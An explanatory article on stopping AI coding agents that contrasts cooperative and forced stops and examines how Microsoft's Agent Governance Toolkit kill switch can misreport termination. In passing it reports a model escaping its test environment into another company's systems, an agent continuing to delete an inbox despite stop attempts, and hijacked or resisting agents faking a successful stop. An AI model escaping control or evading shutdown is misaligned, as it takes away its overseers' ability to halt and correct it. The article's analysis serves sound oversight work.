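# Kill switches for AI agents: asking a process to stop and forcing it to stop

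## What does it mean to stop an AI agent?

A kill switch is a control for halting a machine in an emergency. For an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through other software, the switch is usually software too. An operator triggers it when, for example, the agent starts deleting the wrong files or enters systems it shouldn't. Lawmakers use the term too. Two US congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment and got into the systems of the company Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

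Stopping an AI agent is complicated largely because an agent consists of several programs, usually on more than one machine, and ending one of them can leave the others running.

### The parts of a coding agent

The model produces only text. It can propose shell commands, as OpenAI notes, but a second program, which engineers call the harness, has to run them and return the results. (A shell is the program that runs commands typed as text.) Anthropic's glossary for its coding tool Claude Code includes file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together in what a harness supplies. Usage of "agent" varies. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* applies the word to the control loop around the model, which is roughly the harness alone. The wider sense, model plus harness, is more useful for thinking about stops, because either part can keep going.

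*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model over the internet. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. They continue until the model returns a message with no tool call, so in ordinary operation the model's own output ends the run.

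Suppose the harness of one such agent runs on a developer's server, while the model runs on the provider's machines. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner (a program that executes the project's tests one after another), and the results go back to the model. When the fix works, the harness sends the new code to a code host, a website that stores the project's source. It logs in with an access token, a long secret string that the host accepts in place of a password. A scheduled job, which is an entry in the server's timetable, also starts a new run of the agent at two every night to update outdated libraries.

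The operating system runs each of these local programs as a process. InformIT's *Windows Processes and Threads* explains that each process has an identifier and its own memory, which the system protects from other processes. Microsoft's *Child Processes* defines a child process as one created by another process. The harness, shell and test runner therefore form a process tree with the harness at the root. The model and the code host are not part of that tree.

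### Five things "stop" can mean

Someone who orders this agent to stop could want any of the following:

1. No further model calls. Nothing sends the model another prompt.
2. No running computation. No processor is doing work for the agent, on the server or at the provider.
3. No surviving child processes. The shell and the test runner are gone, even if they were only sitting idle.
4. No usable credentials. The code host refuses the token.
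5. No in-flight or scheduled actions. Nothing already sent to another system is still taking effect there, and nothing is waiting for two in the morning.

If the developer only ends the harness process, that stops the model calls and some of the computation, but nothing else.

Model calls end when the harness stops because, in this example, only the harness makes them. The provider's machine may still be generating a reply to the last prompt, but no program is left to carry out any actions in the reply. This depends on where the loop runs. OpenAI's interface can also run the loop itself, with tools that OpenAI hosts. Ending a program on the developer's server does not by itself end that loop.

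The harness's own computation ends too, but the test runner's does not. On Windows, terminating a process does not terminate its children, according to Microsoft's *Terminating a Process*. On Linux, according to the manual page *_exit(3)*, the children of a process that ends pass to init, the system's first process, or to another process that has registered to take them. They go on running under the new parent. Codex's shell tool accepts a time limit for each command, but if the harness enforces that limit, it no longer applies once the harness has ended.

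Users of coding agents have reported processes that keep running after the program that started them ends. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up when the terminal window is killed*, a reply describes a known issue in which the agent's terminal process ends but the development server it started keeps running in the background. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) retells a bug report from a Codex user with five add-on tool servers, who found 1,319 leftover Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned Node processes (Node runs JavaScript programs) taking up about 37 gigabytes of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. These are second-hand accounts of individual complaints, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is, but they do show that leftover processes can accumulate by the hundred without anyone intending it.

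Killing the harness does not invalidate the access token. The harness's copy disappears with its memory, but the shell may have inherited another, and the code host accepts a valid token regardless of which processes are running on the developer's server. The token stops working only when it expires or someone revokes it at the code host. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* extends the point to agents that have already passed subtasks and keys to other agents: "Killing the parent does not recall the children."

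In-flight actions are those the agent has already sent to another system. If the harness has just pushed new code to the code host, the code remains there, and the host may have begun building and publishing it. Even on the local machine, whether a process's exit cancels pending input and output depends on the implementation, according to the Linux manual page.

Whether the scheduled job still runs depends on where the schedule is stored. In the example, it is stored in the server's timetable, so a new harness starts at two even if the earlier one has been stopped. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes scheduled tasks that belong to a session and start only while the program is running, though resuming a closed session restores most of the tasks that have not expired. Tasks stored in the user's cloud account with Anthropic do not need the developer's machine.

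### Asking and forcing

A text editor on Windows can illustrate the difference between a cooperative stop and a forced one. Clicking the Close button only makes Windows send the editor a message called WM_CLOSE, and the editor's own code determines what happens next. In the sample program in Microsoft's *Closing the Window*, that code displays a box that asks "Really quit?" The program destroys the window if the user clicks OK and leaves it open if the user clicks Cancel.

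A cooperative stop happens only if code in the target program runs and carries out the request to stop. The code that processes the stop message is called a handler. A registered handler, or callback, is a function that the program gives to a kill switch in advance so that the switch can call it when someone orders a stop.

When a user clicks End Task in Task Manager, Windows first sends the program a message asking it to close, as Microsoft's *Why can’t you trap TerminateProcess?* (2004) describes. Windows also has a stronger function, TerminateProcess, after which no more of the program's code runs. Programs cannot intercept it. If they could, according to the article, anyone who wanted an unkillable program would write a handler that hangs, and users would need another function to kill processes that resist TerminateProcess. This is a forced stop, meaning that something outside the target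 carries it out and none of the target's code has to run.

Linux and related systems offer the same two options through signals, which are short notices that the system delivers to a process. MITRE's *Process Termination*, an entry in a catalogue of computer defences, explains that a process may respond to SIGTERM by running its own handler instead of ending, whereas SIGKILL involves no handler.

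Engineers usually ask a process to stop before forcing it, because a process that is forced to stop can't save its work or clean up after itself. Microsoft's guidance on terminating processes recommends that two programs instead agree on a private message that tells the target to shut itself down. This is sensible advice for a harness halfway through rewriting a source file, but it doesn't help with a frozen harness, which can't respond to the message.

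### Why a process may fail to cooperate

When a process doesn't stop on request, the cause is usually mundane. The programmer may never have written a handler for the request, or may have written one and forgotten to register it. The handler may also exist without the program getting round to running it, because many programs check for messages only between pieces of work. In Claude Code, for example, a scheduled prompt that comes due while the model is busy waits until the current turn is over. A harness that handled stop requests the same way would leave them waiting behind the current tool call, and if that call never returned, the harness would never read them.

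Handlers can also fail when they do run. A handler may wait for a reply from a dead network connection, show a "Really quit?" box on a server with nobody at the screen, or do something other than stop the process. A bug report at Apache, the open-source software foundation, describes a Python script running as a service with its own signal handler. The supervising program sent the script the ordinary stop signal, but the script ignored it and kept running, and the supervisor apparently never sent the signal that forces a stop.

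A process can also get stuck inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages all processes. MITRE's entry gives the example of a file system that goes offline while a process is waiting on it. Even SIGKILL, the signal that forces a process to stop, cannot end the process until the kernel finishes the operation.

A stop order can also fail if an attacker has taken over the harness, because the attacker's code then controls the stop handler and can report success while continuing to run. If the order reaches the agent as a line of text in the conversation, it can fail even when the harness is working properly, because what the harness does next depends on what the model writes.

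None of these cases requires the agent to intend anything. A blocked loop has no goals, and a hijacked harness has none of its own. The Stanford article claims that a model doesn't need intent either, only an optimization objective that shutdown would obstruct. That claim concerns how resistance could arise, and experiments are needed to find out how often models resist. To the operator, the cases look alike because the process is still there after the stop request. A stop that needs no cooperation works the same way on a blocked loop and a model that resists, so its designer doesn't have to determine the motive.

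### Ordered, carried out, verified

"We stopped the agent" can report three different facts: someone gave the order, the stop took effect, or someone checked that it had.

Cases where a stop was ordered but not carried out are easy to find. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence, had an agent that began deleting her whole email inbox and kept going despite many attempts to stop it. By her account, as the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, retells it, she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

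Even a forced stop has a delay between the order and the end of the process, though it is smaller and better documented than when a process is asked to stop. According to Microsoft's *TerminateProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)*, a successful call starts the termination and returns immediately, so a program that needs to be sure the process has ended must call a separate function that waits for it. A kill switch therefore needs the result of that wait before it can record that the process has stopped.

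What a user sees on the screen is even weaker evidence that a program has stopped. MITRE's entry mentions xkill, a tool that cuts a program's connection to the display on Unix-like systems. The text editor Emacs keeps running after this, though most users would assume from the vanished window that it had stopped. Claude Code can mislead users in a similar way. If a user attached to a background session presses Ctrl+C twice while the model is idle, the session disappears from the terminal, but a self-paced loop that was waiting there still starts its next round on time. To stop the loop, the user has to press Esc before detaching.

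Verifying a stop means checking for the agent's activity and access afterward, from somewhere other than the agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill," in which an organization tells an agent to stand down and then checks that it is no longer doing anything and can no longer access systems. The article presents this as a test of whether agents will obey, but an agent that ignored the order would still pass if its process was killed and its token revoked a second later.

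In the running example, each meaning of "stop" needs its own check. The provider's usage log shows whether model calls have stopped, the server's process list shows whether the test runner is still running, and a login attempt with the token shows whether the code host still accepts it. The scheduled job is the easiest to miss, because a process list taken at midnight does not show a harness due to start at two.

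## How does a kill switch built on registered handlers work?

A kill switch of this kind is little more than a list of functions, each stored under an agent's name. When someone orders a stop, the switch looks up the name, calls the function and waits a few seconds for it to return. That function, which the agent's developer wrote, does all of the stopping.

For the coding agent described earlier, the function could set a `stop_requested` variable, which the harness would check before each call to the model. The developer could also have the function end the test runner, revoke the access token and delete the job scheduled for two in the morning. Each of these steps takes extra code, and the switch can't detect whether the function does all of them or returns without doing anything.

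Microsoft documents a switch like this in its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages released on 2 April 2026 that check what an agent does while it runs. Microsoft (2026) built the toolkit to plug into extension points that agent frameworks already have, so developers can add it without rewriting their agents. The toolkit mainly intercepts tool calls and compares them with a policy before they go out, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment. The kill switch is one of its emergency controls. The packages are still preview releases, and Rubinlake could cite no production deployments, so the available documents are better evidence of what Microsoft intends the switch to do than of how it performs in use.

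### From the order to the result

The fullest description is Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, a draft specification dated 17 May 2026. The Agent Hypervisor is a software library that supervises agents, unlike an ordinary hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. The draft uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, and applies to the toolkit's versions in every programming language.

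A kill order specifies an agent, a session (a bounded stretch of work that several agents can share) and a reason. The agent's name is a text label such as `did:example:rogue-agent`. The order does not identify a process to the operating system, so the switch depends on a function from the agent's own program.

The draft allows six reasons for a kill, including `manual`, which is for an operator who orders the kill by hand. `session_timeout` means that the session has run past its limit, which is an hour by default. `rate_limit` means that the agent keeps making requests faster than the toolkit permits. For the least trusted agents, the limit is five requests a second, with bursts of up to ten. The toolkit sorts agents into four privilege levels, called rings, and `ring_breach` means that an agent tried something reserved for a more privileged ring. `behavioral_drift` means that an agent's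 behaviour has moved away from the expected pattern. The procedure is the same for every reason, so the reason mainly helps whoever reads the records later.

The sixth reason, `quarantine_timeout`, means that an agent has been in quarantine too long. Quarantine is supposed to isolate a misbehaving agent, and it lasts five minutes by default. However, Microsoft notes in the draft that its reference implementation stores quarantine records without enforcing restrictions at runtime. An agent could therefore work normally throughout its quarantine and then receive a kill order because the quarantine had expired.

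Once it has the order, the switch SHOULD try to pass the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute, another agent registered for the same session. It creates a record for each step and attempts the handoff. If the handoff fails, it marks the step for compensation, meaning that something should undo it.

This sequence is risky because the handoff comes before the attempt to stop the original agent. If the stop fails, two agents have the same step. Running some tests twice wastes a little computing time, but if the step is to pay an invoice, the supplier may get paid twice.

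The switch then calls the agent's callback. The wait MUST have a configurable limit, which defaults to five seconds. The draft lists only failures in its table, but it implies that a callback that returns in time without an error produces `terminated = true`. That value depends on what the agent's own program reports, so it doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

A result of `false` can also be wrong. Suppose a callback needs six seconds to save a large file before it ends the harness. After five seconds, the switch records a timeout and `terminated = false`. The draft doesn't specify what happens to a callback still running at that point. If it keeps running, the agent stops one second after the switch has recorded a failure. A longer limit would avoid this, but the switch would then wait longer whenever a callback really has hung.

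The result has ten fields: an identifier for the kill, the agent, the session, the reason, the time, the list of handoffs, the number of handoffs that succeeded, whether compensation was needed, whether the agent was terminated, and any further details. An operator who wants to know whether the agent stopped needs the ninth field, `terminated`, because the others can all look normal even if the kill stopped nothing.

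### What happens when the callback fails

The draft lists three failures, and all of them give `terminated = false`. The middle column gives examples for the coding agent.

| Failure | Example | What the switch records |
|---|---|---|
| No callback registered | The developer wrote a stop function but forgot to register it | `terminated = false`, with a warning in the log |
| Callback timeout | The stop function is waiting for a reply from a code host that is offline | `terminated = false`, with the timeout |
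| Callback exception | The stop function tries to save a file to a full disk and crashes | `terminated = false`, with the error |

Reporting the result accurately is better than always reporting success, but the procedure ends there. The switch doesn't try again or ask the operating system to end the process.

Microsoft nevertheless lists these failures in a table of operations that "fail closed." A control fails closed if a fault leaves it in the safe position, like a door that stays locked when its card reader breaks. The other checks in the table mostly fit that description. For example, if the toolkit can't check an agent's privileges, it denies access. But when the kill callback fails, the switch makes a record and the agent keeps running, which is much closer to failing open.

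The conformance rules have the same gap. The draft lists 14 requirements for any version of the toolkit. The only one about the kill switch is that it must record results even when a callback fails, so a switch whose callbacks always failed could meet the requirement.

The cleanup rule may make a failed kill harder to repair. After any kill, successful or not, the switch MUST unregister the agent and any substitute. This makes sense after a success, but after a failure the agent is still running and the switch no longer has an entry for it. If the callback is removed with the entry, which is the natural reading, a second kill order fails because there is no callback to run, even if the original problem was only a slow disk. Someone first has to register the agent again, and the program that would normally do this is the one that just failed to respond.

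### A kill order with nothing behind it

Microsoft's tutorial for the toolkit, *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, opens with a program of fewer than ten lines that creates a kill switch and tells it to kill `did:example:rogue-agent` in `session-001`. The program gives the reason as manual and adds a note that the agent exceeded its budget and began using unauthorized interfaces. It then prints the kill's identifier, the agent's name, the reason, the time and the total number of kills, which is 1. After the program, the tutorial says "That's it" and "the agent is terminated."

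No line of this program starts an agent or registers a callback. Under the draft specification, the same order would go as follows:

1. The switch looks for a substitute and unfinished steps. There are none, so it hands nothing over.
2. It looks for the agent's callback, finds none and logs a warning.
3. It records a result with `terminated = false`.
4. It removes the agent's registration, although nobody had registered it.

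The tutorial lists nine of the result's ten fields, leaving out `terminated`. Someone who learned to use the switch from the tutorial would see a kill identifier and a timestamp, but not whether anything had stopped. The count of total kills doesn't show this either, because it goes up with every order. Another sample orders kills of `agent-a`, `agent-b` and `agent-c`, which the program never starts, and gives the expected total as 3.

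A third sample appears to contain a mistake. It registers `did:example:backup-agent` as the substitute, then passes that same identifier to the kill function under the comment "Kill the primary agent." An operator who made this mistake in an emergency would have a record of a kill while the primary agent kept running.

The toolkit's other documentation disagrees with the tutorial. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the package's own page, describes a switch that provides "graceful" termination and hands unfinished steps to substitute agents. The tutorial describes termination as immediate and hard, and states that the public preview hands over nothing. The code on the package page and in the description on PyPI, the public Python package index, also calls the kill function without first registering a callback.

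The documents most likely differ because they describe different stages of the software. An older version of the switch may only have recorded kills, with callbacks, timeouts and the `terminated` field added later or not yet released. The release history doesn't show whether this is right. Microsoft's *Changelog*, in a copy that runs to version 2.2.0 of 17 March 2026, has no entry about kill callbacks, and the changelog page on the project's documentation site has contained only the words ["Documentation coming soon"](Microsoft's *Changelog*).

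A developer can test an installed version by ordering it to kill a nonexistent agent and checking whether the result contains `terminated` and, if so, what its value is. A second test is to register a callback that raises an error, then order that agent's kill twice. If the second result reports a missing callback instead of the error, the switch removes an agent's callback even when the kill fails.

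### Are "compensated" steps really undone?

Some of what the agent started may have to be reversed after a kill, and the toolkit handles this with sagas. A saga is a job with several steps on different systems, and each step can have a second operation that undoes it. In an example on the package page, one address creates a server and another removes it. By default, a step has no undo address.

In the tutorial, an operator kills an agent with three unfinished steps: creating a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), running tests and putting software on a trial server. The result lists all three as "compensated," which Microsoft defines as rolled back.

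It's hard to see what could have rolled the steps back. The order gives the switch only the identifiers of each step and its saga, not an undo address, and nothing in the sample connects the switch to the component that runs sagas. The code might look up the addresses elsewhere, but it's equally possible that the switch attaches the label to every unfinished step. The draft specification only requires the switch to *mark* steps for compensation when a handoff fails, which doesn't undo them.

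Even a real attempt to undo these steps could go wrong, because they were still in progress. The draft's rule for sagas covers a simpler case, in which one step fails and the toolkit undoes the completed steps before it in reverse order. If an agent is killed while creating a pull request, the request may not have reached the code host, so there may be nothing to remove. Other steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. According to the package page, a failed compensation reduces the reputation scores of the agent and its sponsor, but that doesn't clean up the half-finished work. The operator has to check the code host and the trial server to see what is there.

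### Where the switch runs

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation. Such middleware is code that sits between a program and the things it calls. According to a note in the toolkit's documentation, quoted by the vendor Runtime Guard, the policy engine and the agents run in the same process.

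The tutorial's kill switch is also an object inside a Python program. If that program is the harness and it crashes, the switch disappears with it, possibly while the test runner is still running. If the harness freezes completely, it can't run the kill function. Someone outside the program also needs a way to reach the switch. The package has a web interface with 22 endpoints, but its page groups them under sessions, rings, sagas, liability, events and health, with no group for the kill switch.

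The kill switch has to call one of the program's own functions, so it fails when the program freezes. This makes the package page's comparison to a watchdog timer misleading, because a watchdog timer is designed to restart a computer when frozen software stops sending it a regular signal.

Microsoft lists several limits of the toolkit that matter when stopping an agent. The audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The toolkit doesn't track which keys an agent holds or revoke them between tasks, so an access token stays valid after a kill unless the developer's callback revokes it. If a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, it allows every action while the dashboard still displays the agent as "governed." Forgetting to register a kill callback is a similar mistake, but it's easier to miss because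 nothing calls the function until there's an emergency.

Testing can catch such mistakes, but the kill switch seems to have been tested little. Of the 644 tests on the package page, 16 cover the switch and the rate limiter together. Tests need to look for bugs like an earlier one in the toolkit's cost controls, which include a separate kill switch for a whole organization. According to Microsoft, specially crafted numbers could bypass that switch until a fix in March 2026. One of these was NaN, the value that computers use for "not a number." Checking whether NaN is larger than a limit always returns false, so a cost of NaN can pass a check for overspending.

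For production use, Microsoft recommends separate layers around the toolkit, including containers, network rules and access management, to catch attempts to escape. These layers are also the natural place to look for a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on a callback.

### The five language kits

The toolkit has versions for Python, .NET (Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#), TypeScript, Rust and Go. In a feature matrix for version 3.1.0, Microsoft (2026) listed a kill switch for Python and .NET only. The table combines that matrix with the draft specification and the tutorial.

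| Kit | Kill switch, April 2026 | What the program registers | Time limit | Result without a handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | A callback under the specification; nothing in the tutorial | 5 seconds by default under the specification; none in the tutorial | `terminated = false` under the specification; no such field in the tutorial |
| .NET | Yes | A callback, if the kit follows the specification | 5 seconds by default, if it follows the specification | `terminated = false`, if it follows the specification |
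| TypeScript | No | – | – | – |
| Rust | No | – | – | – |
| Go | No | – | – | – |

The table's .NET entry is less certain than it looks. The matrix has a tick for the .NET kill switch, and the .NET kit's inventory lists a `KillSwitch` component, but another list in the same document puts the kill switch among features "only available in Python today." .NET probably does have one, since the inventory is more specific than that list.

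None of the roadmaps for TypeScript, Rust and Go mentioned a kill switch. A month later, the draft specification required all of the kits to conform to it, including by having a kill switch. The toolkit has since reached version 4.1.0, so the missing switches may have been added, and a team that relies on one of these kits should check its own version. General descriptions of the toolkit won't help much. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, for example, credits the toolkit with immediate termination "across the fleet" and doesn't distinguish between languages in that passage.

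All five kits have a policy engine that checks an action before it runs. A team without a kill switch can use the engine to refuse every action an agent attempts, and at least one other product builds its kill switch that way.

### Blocking rules and state files

Governance SDK's *Kill Switch* describes a switch that blocks an agent by adding a rule to the product's policy engine. The engine evaluates rules in order of priority, and the kill rule has the highest priority, 999. From then on, whenever the agent's program calls the `enforce()` function to check whether an action is allowed, the action is denied. Governance SDK also provides functions to block all agents at once and to revive them later.

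This design needs no stop handler, so the developer can't forget to write one. It also works when the model keeps trying to act, provided that the harness checks every action with `enforce()` and obeys the result. But it leaves all the processes running. In the coding agent, the harness would report the refusal to the model, the model might propose a different command, and this could repeat for hundreds of rounds, all of which the developer pays for. The test runner would also keep going, because it was approved before the kill and isn't checked again. Actions that never go through `enforce()` aren't affected.

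HUMMBL's *Kill Switch* instead uses a file that holds one of four modes: normal operation, a halt for non-critical work, a halt for everything, and an emergency mode that also sends alerts and saves a snapshot of the system's state. Every agent is supposed to read the file before every action. An operator can change the mode through a program, from the command line, or by editing the file.

The file's main advantage is that it outlasts the processes. A callback belongs to one running program, so killing one harness has no effect on another that starts later. If the file contains a halt, the new harness would read it before its first action and stop. The halt also survives a reboot and stays in force until someone clears it.

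HUMMBL claims that a change of mode halts the whole fleet in under two seconds. That can only hold for agents that reach their next check within two seconds. An agent that has just started a twenty-minute test run won't check the file until the run ends, and the run itself never checks it. The sample code also keeps the file in a folder named `_state`, using a path relative to the folder where the program was started. Two agents started in different folders would therefore read different files, and a halt written to one file wouldn't reach the agent reading the other. Agents on separate machines also need a shared copy. An agent with permission to write to the folder could clear the halt itself.

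Both of these designs prevent the next action, whereas a callback can in principle interrupt the current one. All three still depend on code in the agent's program, whether a stop function, a call to `enforce()` or a check of a file. In that sense they are cooperative stops, even though the model itself has no control over two of them.

### What handlers are good for

The case for cooperative stops is that the agent's own program has information that nobody else has, such as whether a request to the code host has already gone out. The tutorial's kill function takes its list of unfinished steps from whoever orders the kill. That person may not have an accurate list during an emergency, but a handler could supply one.

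A handler can also save the agent's state. The Agent Hypervisor supports checkpoints, which let an interrupted job resume without repeating steps that already took effect. If the handler writes a final checkpoint before the harness ends, the next run can start from that checkpoint.

Locks are another reason to use a handler. When several agents share a file, one may take an exclusive lock so that the others can't change it. If that agent's process ends suddenly, the lock may stay in place. The toolkit's locks have a time limit, so the other agents would eventually get access, but a handler can release the lock at once.

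A handler can also complete or cancel a database transaction before the agent's process ends. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If the process ends halfway through, the database normally discards the whole group, but it may first need time to detect that the connection is gone, and other programs may have to wait until then.

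QNX, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, gives similar advice for virtual machines. Its page *Shutting down guests and the hypervisor* recommends a controlled shutdown from inside the virtual machine whenever possible, because a machine that stops abruptly may have a corrupt file system when it next starts. The page also names a command, `slay`, that ends the virtual machine from outside.

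An agent's kill switch could combine the two in the same way, giving the handler a few seconds to clean up and then ending the process by force. The Agent Governance Toolkit appears to have most of the parts for this. In the entry for version 1.1.0, Microsoft lists a separate function that tracks process identifiers and uses the forced stops of Linux and Windows, describing it as "Not a simulated kill." But the kill procedure in the draft specification never calls this function. When a callback fails, the switch records `terminated = false`, and someone has to read that record, find the right process and end it.

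## Why can a handler's answer not prove that the agent has stopped?

A result of `terminated = false` at least tells the operator to go and look. `terminated = true` is the riskier record, because nobody searches for a process that has supposedly ended. Microsoft's draft defines the field as whether the agent "was actually terminated", but the switch fills it in from much less than that. The reasoning from the order to the conclusion has four steps:

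1. Someone orders a kill, and the switch calls the registered function.
2. The function returns within the time limit and without an error.
3. The switch records `terminated = true`.
4. The operator concludes that no process of the agent is running.

The switch can observe everything up to step 3. Step 4 is about the operating system's processes, which the switch never examined. That step follows only if this function has ended all of the agent's processes whenever it returns without an error. The developer may have good reasons to believe that, but the return doesn't show it.

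If the handler runs inside the harness's own process, it can return only while that process exists, so a clean return shows that the harness was still running at that moment. The harness may exit a second later, but the return doesn't prove that it will. A handler that really did end its own process would never return. A kill switch in another process would then wait the full five seconds and record `terminated = false`, even though the harness had stopped, and a kill switch in the same process would end before it recorded anything. A handler in a separate supervising program avoids this problem because it can end the harness, wait until it is gone and then return.

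### When the answer is "terminated" and the agent is running

The simplest case is a handler that only sets a flag, such as `stop_requested` in the coding agent. The handler returns within a millisecond, but a harness waiting for a twenty-minute test run won't read the flag until the run ends. The record is wrong until then, or indefinitely if the test runner hangs.

A handler can also stop one thread and leave another running. Threads are separate sequences of instructions that run within one process and share its memory. If the harness calls the model in one thread and uploads files in another, a handler that ends only the first thread returns without an error while the upload continues.

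Another common gap is that child processes can survive the stop. Hitachi's *JP1 Version 12 JP1/Automatic Job Management System 3 Overview*, the manual for a job scheduler, lists which processes end when an operator kills a job. Normally the job's script and the program it started both end, although in one listed arrangement a program started by that program survives. If the script hasn't ended 30 seconds after the request, the scheduler calls TerminateProcess, which ends the script but leaves its children running. Here the forced stop leaves more processes running than the cooperative one, so a result of "killed" would mean only that the script had ended, not the whole job.

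Finally, an attacker who has taken over the harness also controls the handler, and can have it return at once without stopping anything.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, measured similar errors in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, the conventional code for success. This happened in all three runs. In a single run of another test, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command still finished and held up the harness for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by the agent's tools were still alive one second after the harness had exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted.

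These numbers come from one harness, tested by its own builder with a scripted stand-in for the model, so they don't give a rate for other products. A false report can also cause damage later, because a model that reads "aborted" may run the command again even though the first run has already taken effect.

### When the answer is "not terminated" and the agent is dead

Suppose the harness runs out of memory and crashes, and an operator orders a kill ten seconds later. A switch in another process gets no reply and records `terminated = false`, although the harness had already crashed. The six-second handler described earlier produces the same wrong record because it finishes just after the five-second limit.

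This error usually does less harm than the opposite one, since the operator only wastes time looking for a process that isn't there. It can still do serious harm if the operator shuts down a shared server to get rid of the supposed process.

The problem is partly that `terminated` has only two possible values, so after a timeout the switch has to record a "no" even though it can't determine what happened to the agent. Crewroom handles one such case better. When Joshi killed the harness in the middle of a command, the command died with it in all three runs. On resuming, the harness sent the model an accurate but incomplete message that the outcome was unknown and needed checking.

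| Recorded result | No process of the agent is running | Some process of the agent is running |
|---|---|---|
| `terminated = true` | A supervising program ended the whole process tree, waited for it to go and then returned | The handler set a flag, stopped one thread, ended the harness but not its children, or came from an attacker |
| `terminated = false` | The harness crashed before it could reply, or the handler finished after the time limit | The handler hung or failed, or nobody had registered one |

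All four combinations can arise from ordinary faults, and an operator who sees only the recorded result can't tell which column applies. If a handler has worked in fifty drills, its `true` is still decent evidence that a healthy agent has stopped. But people order emergency kills because a program is misbehaving, and drills on healthy programs provide little evidence about that situation.

### Why longer waits, retries and signatures don't help

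A longer time limit gives the six-second handler time to finish, but it doesn't help with the handler that set a flag, because that one returned in the first millisecond. Retries help when the first attempt hit a temporary fault, such as an overloaded disk, but calling the flag handler three times just sets the same flag each time.

Signing the handler's reply prevents a stranger on the network from faking a "terminated" message. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the key's holder and that nobody changed it on the way. But the harness needs the secret key to sign, so an attacker who has taken over the harness can sign false replies. If a faulty handler produces a false reply, an uncompromised harness will sign that too, and the signature will be valid.

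Tamper-evident logs have the same limit. Microsoft's draft requires an audit log in which each entry carries a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, along with the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the hashes no longer match, and the toolkit must treat the entire chain as compromised. But an entry that was wrong when the switch made it still passes the check. The log can help an investigation by showing that nobody has altered the record since then, but it can't show that the agent had stopped.

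Each of these measures improves the answer's delivery or makes it last longer, but the answer still comes from the agent's own program, whose state is in doubt. It would be more useful for the handler to return the identifiers of the processes it reports as ended, because another program could then check whether they are still running. That check would provide the evidence, and it should also search for processes that the handler left out.

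A wrong answer can even prevent the stop that would have worked. Another Apache bug report concerns a process manager that is called an "agent" but has nothing to do with AI. It sent processes the ordinary stop signal and immediately marked them as "Stopped". It also had a timer that would send SIGKILL to any process still running after a set delay, but it didn't start the timer for processes marked "Stopped". A process that ignored the first signal therefore kept running. The fix was to mark a process as "Stopped" only after it had exited.

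### Does the halting problem make a reliable stop impossible?

Alan Turing's halting theorem seems to rule out any guarantee here. It shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses this result to argue that containing a superintelligent machine is incomputable, even if people could write a perfect set of control rules. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar proof that no function Harm(R, D) can decide, for every program R and data D, whether running R on D will harm humans.

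The usual way to prove such a claim is to imagine a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then does something harmful. Anyone who could always tell whether this program will do harm could also tell whether the computation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. *On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, so someone might still be able to analyse a particular agent.

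A forced stop can guarantee that an agent halts even if nobody can compute whether it would halt on its own. The theorem limits prediction, and a forced stop doesn't depend on prediction. Someone can unplug a computer without knowing what its programs would have done next.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system controls work this way. By definition, these mechanisms don't have enough information to predict the program's future steps. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". If the program tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor has no permitted transition and terminates the program.

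A stop order fits the same scheme. If the agent's steps are $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ and the order takes effect after step $s_k$, the rule is that step $s_{k+1}$ must not happen. The monitor allows every step before the order and none after it, so it doesn't have to analyze what the next step would do.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) explains that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it "eventually terminates", but an algorithm can decide whether it terminates within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can simulate it for 100 steps on every possible input of that length. A monitor can also enforce some rules that no advance check could decide, because it can wait and intervene just before the forbidden step.

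A monitor can't enforce the rule "this program must eventually halt", because a program that is still running could halt later and so hasn't yet broken the rule. It can enforce a limit of 100 steps by ending the program there. This also ends some programs that would have finished at step 101. That would be a serious drawback in a payroll system, but an emergency stop is meant to end a program whether or not it would have finished on its own.

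The one real restriction concerns time. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce some limits counted in execution steps but not the same limits counted in seconds, because it can halt a program but not the clock. A forced stop can thus guarantee that the agent takes no further step once the stop has taken effect. Whether the stop takes effect within two seconds also depends on how quickly the machine acts.

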